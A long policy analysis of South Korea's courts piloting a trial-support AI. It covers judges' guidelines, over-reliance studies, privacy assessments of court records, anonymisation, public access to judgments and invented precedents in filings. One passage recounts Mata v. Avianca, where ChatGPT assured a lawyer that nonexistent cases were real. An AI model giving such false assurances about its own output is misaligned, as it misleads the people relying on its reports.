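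The Judiciary Artificial Intelligence Committee, launched the following month, advises the head of the NCA. It has eight members, including the head of the country's AI Safety Institute and experts from universities and companies, as MLex reported in *Committee formed to oversee wider use of AI by judges* (2025). One of its tasks is to assess what legal framework the courts need, including amendments to the Supreme Court's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court announced establishment of Judicial Artificial Intelligence Committee*.

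Those amendments could matter a good deal because Article 108 of the constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules on judicial proceedings and court administration, within the limits of statute. The court could probably require judges to record their use of the system, or to tell the parties about it, without waiting for the National Assembly to pass a law.

The most practical document is the guidebook that the NCA planned to send to judges from March 2026. A group of eight judges and a secretary, led by presiding judge Kwon Changhwan, began work on it in October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. Its checklist includes these questions:

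- Did the judge use the output only as reference material and make the final decision personally?
- Did the judge verify the output separately, on the assumption that it may contain errors?
- Did the judge define the purpose of using AI and how much personal data it would process?

The guidebook also has a routine for writing prompts. The judge gives the AI a role, a task, a goal, the background and the format of the answer, adds instructions based on the first response, and verifies the result. Twenty worked examples range from easy to advanced. In an easy one, the AI makes the gist of a judgment more readable. In an intermediate one, it calculates a detention period in a spreadsheet, and in an advanced one, it reviews whether an international convention applies to a case.

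Some of the suggested techniques are hard to reconcile with the first question on the checklist. In the guidebook's example of breaking a problem into parts, the judge asks the AI to list the facts that each of the plaintiff's claims requires, determine whether each fact is satisfied, and derive a final conclusion. That is most of what a judge does in a civil case. A judge could use the result to check a conclusion already reached, which seems harmless. But a judge who uses the prompt first starts with the AI's conclusion, and agreeing with it takes less work than disagreeing. The order matters more than the technique, but the published description doesn't specify which should come first.

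The guidebook is about commercial tools, so it doesn't directly settle what judges may do with the courts' own system. The NCA does not appear to have published separate rules of use for the pilot. The two sets of known rules compare like this:

| Question | Commercial tools | Trial-support AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the answer? | The judge | The user |
| May a judge enter details of a case? | Yes, within a defined purpose and scope for personal data | No known rule |
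| May it help with the wording of a decision? | Yes, the guidebook has an example | No known rule |
| Must the judge keep a record of use? | No known rule | No known rule |
| Must the judge tell the parties? | No known rule | No known rule |

The gaps probably do little harm while the system only looks up the law, because the general duty to verify covers most of what can go wrong. They will matter more once it summarises briefs. The courts evidently regard the standards as unfinished. The Judicial Policy Research Institute (사법정책연구원), an independent research body under the Supreme Court, lists among its 2026 projects a study to set legal and ethical standards for the judiciary's use of AI and apply them in trials, according to its *2026년도 연구과제 등*. The pilot opened before the institute could have finished that study.

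### Does the AI Basic Act reach the courts?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks before the pilot opened. It exempts AI used solely for defence or national security but has no exemption for courts. Most of its duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that includes state bodies that develop AI or provide services with it. KT very likely qualifies as a developer. The NCA arguably counts as an operator too, since it provides an AI service to judges.

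Even so, the Act gives litigants very little protection. An operator has to tell users that a service runs on generative AI, but the users here are judges and staff, who already know this. The stronger duties, such as risk management, human oversight and explanations of results, apply to "high-impact" AI. The Act's list of high-impact fields includes health care, hiring, loan decisions and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations, but not court rulings. One entry covers decisions by public bodies that affect the public, but its examples concern eligibility and charges for public services, and a search tool for judges is a poor fit.

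The pilot is therefore probably (perhaps 80%) outside the high-impact category. The later functions are less clearly outside it, and the sentencing-support AI even less so, because a prison sentence affects a person's rights more than a loan refusal does. The government can add fields to the category by presidential decree. But having a ministry inspect the software that judges use in lawsuits against ministries would raise the same concern about independence that led the courts to build their own system. A Supreme Court rule would avoid that concern.

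The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classifies systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) explains that Article 14 also requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to remain aware that they may over-rely on it.

### Should AI decide the simple cases?

Lee Ho-sun, the law professor who suggested letting AI deliver conclusions in summary cases, told The Korea Times that this would free more judges for trials that need real deliberation. But he warned that judges might check the output at first and then come to depend on it without adequate cross-checking. He called for clear guidelines on where courts may use AI.

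Yoo reported that the two senior judges who spoke in June 2025 wanted AI only to help judges better exercise their own conscience.

Lee's proposal is less radical than it sounds, because Korean courts already let officials who are not judges issue payment orders, which tell a debtor to pay an undisputed sum. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the case becomes an ordinary lawsuit before a judge. In 2009 the Constitutional Court upheld letting such officials set litigation costs, largely because a party could still take the matter to a judge. On similar reasoning, a payment order drafted by AI might survive a challenge under Article 27 if the debtor had the same right to object.

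This safeguard only works for people who use it. A tenant who doesn't understand the notice, or never sees it, won't object, and nobody will discover that the order was wrong. Criminal summary orders, in which a judge imposes a fine based only on the case papers, have the same weakness and higher stakes, because the defendant ends up with a conviction.

Lee's own warning also applies most to routine cases. If the system drafts 1,000 simple decisions and gets 30 wrong, a careful judge who catches 80% of the errors lets six through. If the same judge starts skimming after months of mostly correct drafts and catches only 30%, 21 get through.

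But if a better system gets only five of the 1,000 wrong, a judge who catches none of them still lets through fewer errors than the careful judge did. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous when judges' trust grows faster than the system's accuracy. The pattern of errors also matters, because individual judges make scattered mistakes, while a program may make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, such as those where the tenant paid part of the deposit in cash.

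### Do judges rely on AI too much?

To find out, researchers have to measure two things: how far people move towards the advice, and whether the advice was any good. A common measure of the first is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

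Suppose a judge would deduct 3 million won from a deposit, the system suggests 5 million, and the judge settles on 4 million. The weight of advice is 1/2 because the judge moved halfway to the system's figure. The judge relied on the system too little if 5 million was right, and too much if 3 million was right. The measure therefore can't show over-reliance until someone establishes the correct answer, which is hard to do for a legal question.

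In the most relevant experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT in Pakistan. This assistant answers questions by searching about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes, and cites its sources in footnotes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group of 1,197 got the tool and six 90-minute lessons on using it, including how to guard against false citations. Another 180 got the tool and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 got only the general course.

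The judges worked on the researchers' own platform, which logged their prompts. Nearly 60% of the prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges delegated more, asking the AI to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. Judges who took the lessons sent about 212 prompts each, so a typical one sent perhaps 40 of this last kind.

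These judges delegated a lot, even though they had taken lessons in responsible use. That gives Lee's worry some factual support and weakens the idea that judges will naturally be wary of such tools. It doesn't prove over-reliance, because a judge can ask for a decision and then reject it.

The results for the courts' output are more reassuring. Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. For a typical increase in exposure, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average. That fall isn't statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so it is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but it is decent evidence against a large rise in appeals.

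Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had both the tool and the lessons, against 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs, and their pooled verdict matched the model's in 70.6% of them, nearly as often as the two lawyers agreed with each other.

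Neither result would necessarily reveal over-reliance. The losing party has to notice an error before appealing on it. A language model comparing two opinions can rate one highly for clear reasoning even if it relies on an outdated precedent. The best test would be how often higher courts reverse the rulings, but those appeals may take years. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, doubted that the study shows better as well as faster justice, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. The article also notes that the researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of its wrong answers ended up in judgments.

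The most useful finding for the NCA may be about training. The Pakistani course moved judges towards using AI to improve and summarise text and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. The Korean pilot only answers legal questions, so the Korean courts started with the kind of use the course steered judges away from. They had a reason, since a search tool stays further from the decision than a drafting tool does, and citations make checking easier, though JudgeGPT had citations too. Still, this choice makes training more important. The judiciary has set up an AI education centre, and AI was already the most requested topic when its training institute planned seminars for 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Judiciary Establishes AI Education Center* reported.

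Training might also encourage judges to use the system more. Pakistani judges who got the tool without the lessons logged in about ten times on average, compared with 56 for those who took them. Some of the Korean judges who have stopped using the pilot may never have learned what it is good for, although irrelevant results are reason enough to stop.

Withholding an official tool from judges wouldn't remove the risk. In the control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, 55% of judges described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. A judge whose internal system is poor may use a good commercial one instead.

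Older research covers risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, most of it American, and finds that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, which counts against the view that judges defer to anything a computer produces.

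The review is weaker evidence about legal search, which it doesn't cover. A judge can compare a risk score with the defendant in the courtroom and reject it, but has nothing to reject when a search misses a precedent. The risk scores are also only moderately accurate. In one set of studies that the review covers, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so judges may be right to override them often. Judges might defer much more to a system that is usually right.

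Over-reliance is probably not the pilot's main problem for now, since the judges quoted in November barely trusted the system. The NCA could measure the risk before the later phases by giving judges closed cases with summaries that contain planted errors, such as a missing defence or an overruled precedent, and counting how many they catch. With 200 judges, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Repeating the test with the same judges a year later would show whether they had begun checking less carefully, as Lee expects.

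### What a party can find out

A tenant who loses a case may want to know whether the judge used the system. No known Korean rule requires the judge to disclose it. At the New York seminar, Seo Yoon Lee described a model that Korean courts had proposed. Under it, AI can be used only if all parties know about it and consent, people review everything it produces, and judges make the final decision. Melnitsky doesn't name the body that proposed the model. The pilot opened ten days after Melnitsky's report appeared, and there is no sign that it follows this model.

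Requiring the parties' consent would be strange for legal search. Judges don't ask the parties before opening a legal commentary, and a party with a weak case could refuse just to slow the judge down. Disclosure is much more clearly useful when the system summarises the parties' own briefs, because the parties are best placed to spot mistakes. The court could send each side the summary of its brief and ask for corrections before the hearing. A landlord's lawyer would quickly notice if the summary left out a defence, and the judge wouldn't have to reread the whole file to find the omission.

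It is also unknown whether the NCA keeps the questions that judges type, for how long, and who can read them. If one judge discovered that the system had presented an overruled precedent as good law, the NCA could use logs to find the other judges who received the same answer, whereas without logs it could only warn everyone.

A serious argument against keeping a record of judges' questions is that they reveal what a judge is thinking before the ruling, and the Court Organization Act keeps judges' deliberations secret. In 2018 an internal inquiry found that the NCA had collected information on judges' views and activities. Judges who remember that may not want it to hold a record of what they looked up in a politically sensitive case. One compromise would be to store the answers and sources separately from the judge's name and require a court order to reconnect them.

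A party is unlikely to get the logs. Parties can inspect the case record, but a judge's research normally isn't part of it.

### Can an appeal correct the error?

A party who appeals usually doesn't need to know whether an error came from the judge or the system, because the appeal is against the ruling itself. Misreading a precedent is an error whichever of them did it. The party has two weeks from receiving the judgment to appeal in a civil case, and seven days from its announcement in a criminal case.

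How easily a party can find an error depends on what kind it is. If the judgment cites a ruling that doesn't exist or doesn't support the point, a lawyer can look it up. According to the R Street Institute, US federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after parties pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. If the system missed a precedent, the judgment won't show it, so the lawyer has to know about the precedent already or find it independently. Errors are hardest to detect in small claims, currently those of up to 30 million won, because the judgment may leave out its reasons. If it does, a tenant disputing 5 million won of a deposit without a lawyer would see only the result.

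Appeals also protect parties less well if the appeal judges use the same system. Suppose a trial judge and an appeal judge, each researching by hand, miss the decisive precedent 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in only 1% of cases. If both rely on one system that fails to find it 10% of the time, both could miss it in as many as 10% of cases. The parties' lawyers reduce this risk when they search with other tools. Appeal judges could reduce it further by doing at least some of their research without the system.

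After the second instance, a party has few ways to challenge a ruling. The Supreme Court considers legal errors, and in civil cases it can dismiss an appeal without a full review. However, one ground for full review is that the ruling interprets a law contrary to the Supreme Court's own precedent, which should cover many of the errors a bad search would cause. Once a judgment is final, a court can reopen it only on a short list of grounds, which doesn't include misreading the law.

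A party could argue in a complaint to the Constitutional Court that a judge who let the system decide had denied them a trial by a judge under Article 27. The party would need evidence of what the judge did, and the logs may be the only source.

A party who wants compensation has even less chance. Under the Supreme Court's case law, the state pays damages for a wrong ruling only in exceptional circumstances, for example if the judge acted with an unlawful or improper purpose. Copying a wrong answer from the system in good faith would almost certainly not qualify. A judge can be disciplined for neglect of duty, with suspension for up to a year as the heaviest penalty, but an ordinary legal mistake rarely amounts to neglect. The Judicial Policy Research Institute is studying how other countries apply the crime of distorting the law. In Germany, the best-known example, the crime requires intent,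 so carelessness with an AI answer would not qualify.

Litigants may soon face more specific penalties than judges do. 이데일리 reported in *판사 10명 중 8명 “AI가 지어낸 가짜 판례 받아봤다”* (2026) that the courts are preparing a legal basis for fining parties who cite invented precedents in their filings. Fining judges for the same mistake would threaten their independence, because whoever imposed the fine would gain influence over their rulings. It would be safer to require the judge who signs a ruling, or a named colleague on the panel, to open every precedent it cites. This rule would also make clear who must check the precedents when someone else entered the query.

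## What happens to the personal data in court records?

A tenant suing to recover a deposit gives the court a lease, a home address, a phone number and a bank account number. The lease usually shows the landlord's details too, and sometimes both parties' resident registration numbers, which most Koreans keep for life. The trial-support project uses documents like these, and there is no sign that anyone asked the people named in them for permission.

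The project plan covers 7,243,781 judgments, complaints, briefs and similar documents for AI search and training, and more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts. It also includes a function that extracts a particular person's address and contact details from case records. 최 reported these figures from the office of Kim Dong-a, the lawmaker who also criticised the project's spending. KT counts 8.38 million documents, about 1.1 million more, perhaps because the plan gives a minimum or KT includes transcripts.

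The pilot searches rulings and other legal materials, so the complaints and briefs matter mainly for training and for the later functions. They are more sensitive than rulings because they contain one side's allegations rather than the court's findings. If a tenant accuses a landlord of fraud and the court rejects the accusation, the complaint still links the landlord's name to fraud.

It is unclear how many court records the address function will search. Searching one lawsuit's file for a defendant's new address is fairly harmless, since the clerk handling the suit can already read the whole file. Searching all 7.24 million documents would find many more addresses, but it could also let someone inside the courts locate a woman who has left a violent husband and given her new address in an unrelated case. If the NCA limited the function to the case at hand, it would lose only part of the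 benefit.

### Did the NCA need a new privacy assessment?

A privacy impact assessment is a review of what could go wrong with the personal data in a system, ideally done before the system starts. Under Article 33 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Prighter's *Privacy Impact Assessment* reproduces, public institutions must have a designated outside body assess certain collections of personal data. The assessors consider the kind of data, the number of people, the safeguards and the chance of a breach, according to Prighter's *Criteria for Privacy Impact Assessment*.

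The NCA did not assess the trial-support AI separately. According to Kim's office, this was because a 2022 assessment of the new electronic litigation system had found no problems. The office objects that the courts' own privacy rule requires an assessment of the changed part when the way a system operates changes. The NCA does not appear to have replied in public, so the only account of its reasoning comes from a critic.

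The courts have their own rule because the Act treats them separately from ministries. Articles 9 and 12, as translated by KLRI, let the courts adopt their own privacy plan and guidelines, and the Supreme Court also makes the rules for their impact assessments. 최 only paraphrases the rule in dispute, but the paraphrase closely matches Article 35 of the Act's enforcement decree, which covers other public institutions. The courts very probably modelled their rule on that article. Under the decree, an institution needs a new assessment if it changes the *unyong chegye* of a collection that assessors have already reviewed. The phrase means the way the collection is run (not a computer operating system), and the decree gives the search system as an example.

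Kim's office has the better argument under that wording, because AI search across millions of documents is a new way of searching them. The 2022 assessors also couldn't have examined the consortium's access to the documents, because the NCA didn't sign the contract until 2025.

Even if the NCA argued that the trial-support AI is a separate system and not a change to the old one, new collections also need an assessment if they are large enough. One threshold is sensitive data or identification numbers for at least 50,000 people, and another is data of any kind on at least a million people. The courts' collection almost certainly passes the first, because it would do so if one document in 145 contained a different person's health details, criminal record or registration number.

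A better defence would be that the consortium had removed names and other details so thoroughly that the documents no longer contained personal data. But Kim's office reported a different reason, and this defence wouldn't cover a function designed to find people's addresses. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the courts' rule required a new assessment. The remaining doubt is mostly about the rule's exact wording and what the 2022 assessment covered.

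A public hospital in a similar situation, planning to give doctors mobile access to electronic patient records, treated a privacy impact assessment as mandatory. It cited the two size thresholds and the provision on changed operation. According to 경북대학교병원's summary of the result, *의료진용 모바일 EMR 시스템 개인정보 영향평가서 요약본*, the assessment took under eight weeks in 2024 and cost less than 30 million won, about 0.2% of the price of the courts' contract. Assessing the courts' system would be a bigger job, but even at ten times the price, cost would be a poor reason to skip it.

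The NCA still has time to do one before the courts add the riskier functions. Financial News reported in October 2026 that the courts planned in 2027 and 2028 to develop functions that analyze disputed issues and review new cases.

It is also unclear whether the courts may train AI on these documents at all, because people filed them to win lawsuits. In July 2026 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, announced plans for a special rule on AI development for public or social purposes. The rule would let developers use personal data in its original form if they adopt tailored safeguards, according to ZDNet Korea's *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축* (2026). The plan suggests that the regulator considers the current law uncertain. The courts could argue that they hold the documents partly to improve trials. That argument seems reasonable for a search tool,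 but less so for training a company's model.

### What the internal network protects against

The internal network keeps questions and documents away from outside AI services and blocks logins from the public internet, but separate networks didn't prevent the courts' largest known leak. In May 2024 police announced that North Korean hackers had taken about 1,014 gigabytes of data from the courts by early 2023. Investigators could identify only 4.7 gigabytes of it, so they don't know whose data was in the rest. The privacy regulator fined the NCA in January 2025 after finding that it had left connections open between its internal and external networks and had stored documents with unencrypted resident registration numbers.

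정 reported roughly 240,000 hacking attempts on the courts in the first eight months of 2026, 2.36 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Many were probably automated scans with little chance of success, so the count is a better measure of how much attention the courts attract than of how close anyone came to breaking in.

The 1 billion won of security money that the NCA failed to spend was meant for equipment against attacks that overload the electronic litigation portal and the Supreme Court's website. Such attacks can take a site offline but don't usually steal files, so the unspent money is also less relevant here. The lack of an AI-based security system is more relevant. The courts planned one in December 2025, but it still had no construction date in October 2026, according to Financial News.

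A search system also makes stolen access more useful to a thief. Someone who breaks into a system that has processed 7.24 million documents can search for the ones that mention a particular company's debts, rather than having to read through a pile of stolen scanned PDFs.

The network doesn't stop people already inside it from seeing records they shouldn't. When software cuts a case file into passages and copies them into a search store, the passages don't automatically keep the file's access limits, so a clerk could ask about a neighbour's divorce and get an answer. To prevent this, developers have to record who may read each passage, and the software has to filter out passages the user may not read before the model receives any text. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential passages is much weaker, because models don't follow instructions reliably.

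The NCA could detect some of this snooping from logs, but full logs would also record what judges look up. A reasonable compromise would be to flag only questions that contain a private person's name, since few questions about the law need one.

### Contractors, deletion and what a model remembers

The consortium's engineers probably need to work with real court documents to find out why a search fails or a summary leaves something out. The NCA does not appear to have published the rules on their access.

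One of the four companies, LBox, has a particular interest in the documents because its business needs a large collection of judgments. 비즈한국's *Judgments are Money* describes how LBox collects lower court judgments, anonymises them and sells access to law firms. There is no sign that LBox has taken anything from the courts, and it would lose far more by getting caught than the documents are worth. Still, the NCA could settle most doubts by publishing who may open the documents, on which machines, and what they may copy out.

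Kim's office also complained that the rules on processing the data and destroying it after the project aren't public. That is true of the terms for this project, such as the date by which the consortium must wipe its working copies, but the judiciary's general rules are public. Under amendments printed in 법원공보 (2019), the courts' official gazette, officials must check that a data file was destroyed and record its destruction in a register. Retention periods have upper limits, and the judiciary must publish a summary of registered and deleted files every year.

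The general rules are also poorly suited to trained models. A language model can memorise parts of its training documents, especially text that appears many times. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Wiping the court documents might therefore not remove everything the model had learned from them. The courts' guideline defines irrecoverable destruction partly by what current technology can do at a reasonable cost, so the NCA could argue that it need not retrain a large model to remove one landlord's data.

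Personal data is much easier to remove from a search store than from a trained model. Once staff delete a document's passages and their index entries, the system can no longer retrieve them. This is a good reason to use complaints and briefs only for search, not for training.

KT plans to sell the model to other customers, so it could also be used outside the courts. KT hasn't said whether the legal data it used for further training included case records. If it did, and if KT may reuse the trained version elsewhere, names could leave the court network in the model itself, without anyone copying a document. A contract term that keeps the trained version inside the courts would remove most of this risk. Of the unpublished terms, the one on reuse probably matters most to people named in the records.

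### Can the courts just remove the names?

Removing names before training would reduce most of these risks. Since 2019, the courts' own guideline has required officials to process data anonymously whenever that is enough for the purpose, according to 법원공보. For example, a judge researching repair costs does not need the name of a landlord in an old case. It is unknown whether the consortium removes names from the documents it processes.

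Software looks for names, addresses and numbers in the court records and replaces them with labels like A and B. Many Korean given names are also ordinary words, so some are hard to spot. Each person also has to keep the same label throughout. If a landlord is A on the first page and C on the fourth, the model may treat A and C as two people and misinterpret the dispute.

Even very good software leaves a lot behind at this scale. Suppose a document contains 40 identifying details and the software catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

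$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 0.33$$

That would leave some personal data in about 2.4 million of the 7.24 million documents. At 99.9%, the number would fall to about 284,000. In practice, the misses would probably cluster in badly scanned documents, so fewer documents would be affected, but some would have many details left.

The facts of a case can also identify people. If a judgment describes a dentist on a small island whose sister sued him over their mother's building, other islanders could work out who he is even if the judgment calls him "A". Deleting his occupation, the place and the family relationship would protect him, but a judge comparing inheritance disputes may need to know at least how the parties are related.

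Removing names is hardly an option for the later functions, because a summary of an ongoing case has to show the judge who owes money to whom. The personal data has to be protected instead by limiting access and keeping the case file out of any training.

### Who else can search the judgments?

Privacy is also the main reason the public has less access to judgments than judges do. Judges can use the pilot to search rulings going back to 2013. The public can read Supreme Court precedents for free and search for lower court judgments online, but they must pay 1,000 won to open each lower court judgment, and the names are removed. Criminal judgments have generally been available this way only once they were final. In December 2025 the National Assembly passed an amendment to open up more criminal judgments that are not yet final.

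Court judgments used to be harder to access. *온라인상에서의 판결문 공개와 개인정보보호의 문제*, an older paper from Seoul National University's Center for Law & Technology, describes a system in which people had to enter the court, the case number and a party's name to see a criminal judgment online. They therefore couldn't use it to find similar cases they didn't already know about. The paper proposed keyword search, with identifying details removed from the text.

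The remaining gap can affect a lawsuit. A tenant without a lawyer who wants to read 30 judgments about worn floors pays 30,000 won and has to guess which ones to open. Most lawyers pay tens of thousands of won a month for a commercial search service, according to 비즈한국. The judge may find a lower court ruling that neither side has seen, so the tenant has no chance to explain why her floor was different. A judge can easily fix this by naming the ruling at a hearing and asking both sides to comment.

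The Korean Bar Association wants wider disclosure of judgments to start with lawyers only. One of its officials told 비즈한국 that leaks of personal information are inevitable even after anonymisation, and that commercial use could leave the legal market driven by profit. Start-ups want the judgments open to everyone and expect to build services that draft complaints and legal opinions without a lawyer, or that predict how a trial will end.

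The bar and the start-ups both have money at stake. The bar strictly prohibits AI drafting of that kind, and the start-ups would get their raw material for little or nothing. The bar is right that anonymisation lets some personal data through, but that is a better reason to withhold the most sensitive kinds of case than to restrict access to lawyers. Lawyers can already buy access from companies like LBox, so a lawyers-only rule would mainly keep out people who can't afford a lawyer. Article 109 of the constitution also makes trials and judgments public in principle, so anyone who wants to restrict access to them has to justify it.

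The public AI search system that the NCA announced on 9 June 2026 is meant to help people search lower court judgments without knowing the legal terms, according to 뉴스핌's *대법, 'AI 지능형 판결문 검색 시스템' 개발 추진* (2026). The tenant could describe her floor and the landlord's bill without knowing what a lawyer would call the dispute. The system would make published judgments much easier to find, but it wouldn't by itself open more judgments to the public or abolish the fee.

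The new system would also make people easier to find. Poor search tools have protected the dentist by accident, because a curious neighbour needs either the case number or a lucky choice of keywords. With the new system, the neighbour could type in the story as people on the island tell it. Removing names can't prevent this, since the facts are enough to find the judgment. The NCA could reduce this risk by leaving out family cases and sexual offences, and by matching questions to the legal issue in a judgment while giving little weight to the parties' occupations and home towns. With these limits, the tenant would still find the rulings she needs on worn floors.

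## Can the system help courts deal with invented precedents in filings?

Tenants and lawyers who ask a chatbot for rulings, rather than using a court search, can't be sure that the rulings exist, and Korean judges now have to deal with invented precedents in filings. Lee (2026) reported in *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs* that the NCA has had a task force on false AI-generated claims and evidence since November 2025. The task force published its proposals on 31 March 2026, before anyone had measured the problem. As late as October, the NCA told the lawmaker Kim Han-kyu that it did not count cases with invented precedents, according to Financial News. That month it surveyed judges to find out how common such cases were so that it could plan countermeasures, 이데일리 reported.

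### What the judges reported

The Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges who handle civil, family and administrative cases, from 6 to 16 October, and published the results on 2 November. The Korea Herald gave both the number of judges and the percentage for most answers, so the number who answered each question can be worked out:

| Answer | Judges | Published share | Implied base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen a nonexistent precedent cited | 196 | 80.7% | 243 |
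| Had seen a false precedent cited | 159 | 65.4% | 243 |
| Had seen a false or nonexistent law cited | 41 | 16.9% | 243 |
| Had seen a false or nonexistent thesis or publication cited | 10 | 4.1% | 243 |
| Said that lawyers had made such citations | 136 | 57.6% | 236 |

The 243 may be all the judges who answered the question, or only those who had seen some kind of false citation, as The Korea Herald's wording suggests. The second reading better explains how 236 judges could answer the follow-up question about who had made the citations. But 243 is only 67.5% of 360, and the same article says that about 80% of judges had seen nonexistent or false precedents. The second reading is consistent with that figure only if about 300 judges answered the opening question. Under either reading, at least 196 of the 360, or 54%, had seen a nonexistent precedent. The true share is probably higher, because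 judges who skipped the question may have seen one too.

Even 80% of judges doesn't mean that invented precedents are in a large share of cases. Suppose each judge has handled 500 cases since chatbots became common, and each case has the same independent chance *p* of containing one. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{500}=0.807$$

gives *p* ≈ 0.0033, or about one case in 300. The real rate could be several times higher, since the survey counts a judge who has seen 20 the same as a judge who has seen one.

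The Korea Herald also reports that 164 judges said "they themselves" had cited false precedents. This is almost certainly a mistranslation, because such an admission from nearly half the judges surveyed would have been the headline. 이데일리 wrote that false citations came from lawyers' filings and from the parties themselves (*dangsaja bonin*), meaning litigants who write their own filings. The 164 judges were most likely describing those litigants.

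On this reading, 164 of 236 judges (69%) had seen false citations from litigants and 136 had seen them from lawyers. These add up to 300, so at least 64 judges had seen both. Measures aimed only at lawyers would therefore miss a large part of the problem, though the figures count judges rather than filings and don't show which group causes more of it.

Nearly 92% of respondents wanted institutional measures, such as a legal basis for fines, a duty to verify citations, and discipline for lawyers who repeatedly cite false information.

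### What false citations look like

In an April 2026 ruling on the return of a deposit, the Seoul High Court noted in a footnote that three case numbers in the defendant's appeal brief all appeared not to exist, Financial News reported. At the Daegu High Court, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Supreme Court precedent. The court asked for clarification, and the lawyer answered with another precedent that didn't exist either, according to a June article in The Korea Herald. The Seoul Southern District Court ruled for the plaintiff in an investment dispute and wrote that the defendant's claims rested on nonexistent precedents. (The defendant may well have lost anyway.)

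Other lawyers cited real law for things it doesn't contain. At the Ulsan District Court, a lawyer relied on a Supreme Court precedent unrelated to the case, and later admitted finding it with Google's Gemini and not reviewing it properly. A lawyer in Gwangju cited Article 451 of the Civil Procedure Act, which lists the grounds for reopening a final judgment, but described something unrelated. These errors are harder to find because the cited sources exist, and someone has to read them to notice the mistake.

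One Seoul judge told the newspaper that nonexistent precedents used to go in the footnotes of judgments, but there are now so many that they go in brackets in the main text. The judge now has to check every cited precedent, and most of that time goes on citations that turn out to be sound. If one case in 300 contains an invented precedent and checking a case's citations takes ten minutes, judges spend 50 hours checking for each such case they find. Judges would read the most important precedents anyway, so the extra work is in checking the minor ones, which they could once take on trust.

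### The remedies so far

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case-number check | Software | On the courts' public portal since February |
| Naming the false citation in the judgment | Nothing new | Judges do this |
| Making the party pay litigation costs | A decision by the court | Available, but the NCA keeps no count |
| Restricting the use of the brief in court | A decision by the court | Available, but the NCA keeps no count |
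| Asking the Korean Bar Association to discipline a lawyer | A request by the court | Available, but the NCA keeps no count |
| Duty to disclose AI use and verify its output | A change to the Rules of Civil Procedure | Proposed in March, no sign of adoption |
| Fines | A change to statute | In preparation in November, no sign of a law |

The NCA posted the task force's measures on the courts' internal bulletin board at the end of March but issued no internal guideline. It told Kim Han-kyu that a uniform guideline would be inappropriate because judges have to weigh the facts of each case, how the party behaved and what effect the false material had. That is reasonable, since a tenant who trusted a chatbot once doesn't deserve the same treatment as a lawyer who, when asked about an invented precedent, cites another. The NCA could still record costs orders and disciplinary requests without telling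 any judge what to do, and it would then know whether the existing measures deter anyone before it asks for new ones.

Costs orders are probably a weak deterrent, because the losing side in a Korean civil suit normally pays most of the costs anyway. Restricting the brief is much more serious, because written arguments generally count only once the party presents them at a hearing, and the party can lose the argument along with the citation. Discipline applies only to lawyers, but fines could apply to parties too. The Korea Herald's June article described the planned amendment as covering attorneys, while Lee's report of the task force's proposals also mentioned the parties.

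The disclosure duty would require a party to tell the court and the other side about any use of AI. The courts could adopt it soonest, because it needs only a Supreme Court rule, not a new law. Eight months after the proposal, judges' representatives were still asking for new procedural rules. Disclosure alone would become less useful as more people use AI. If nine filings in ten carry the notice, judges can't use it to decide which ones to check.

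A duty to verify is better because it applies to the mistake itself, but the rule would have to define verification. 정 (2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, recalls the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its precedents were real. It answered that they were and that he could find them in two legal databases. He didn't look, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty for a brief that cited six nonexistent cases. 정 concludes that asking the AI again is not verification, and that someone has to check in an official source that each cited source exists and what it says. The same applies to judges, whose guidebook includes prompts for testing whether cited cases are authentic. These prompts are safe only if the tool looks the cases up in an official source.

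Rules for companies that sell legal AI are no further along. The Ministry of Justice set up a committee in February to consider guidelines, and it had met five times by July. Financial News reported that, as of October, the ministry had not decided whether to publish guidelines or what they would contain.

### What a lookup can and can't settle

Checking whether a case exists doesn't require AI, only a register of case numbers. The portal has a window where anyone can enter a case number, and a message appears if there is no such case. Financial News reported that this message appears for the numbers in the Seoul High Court's footnote. The check would presumably also have caught both of the Daegu lawyer's precedents.

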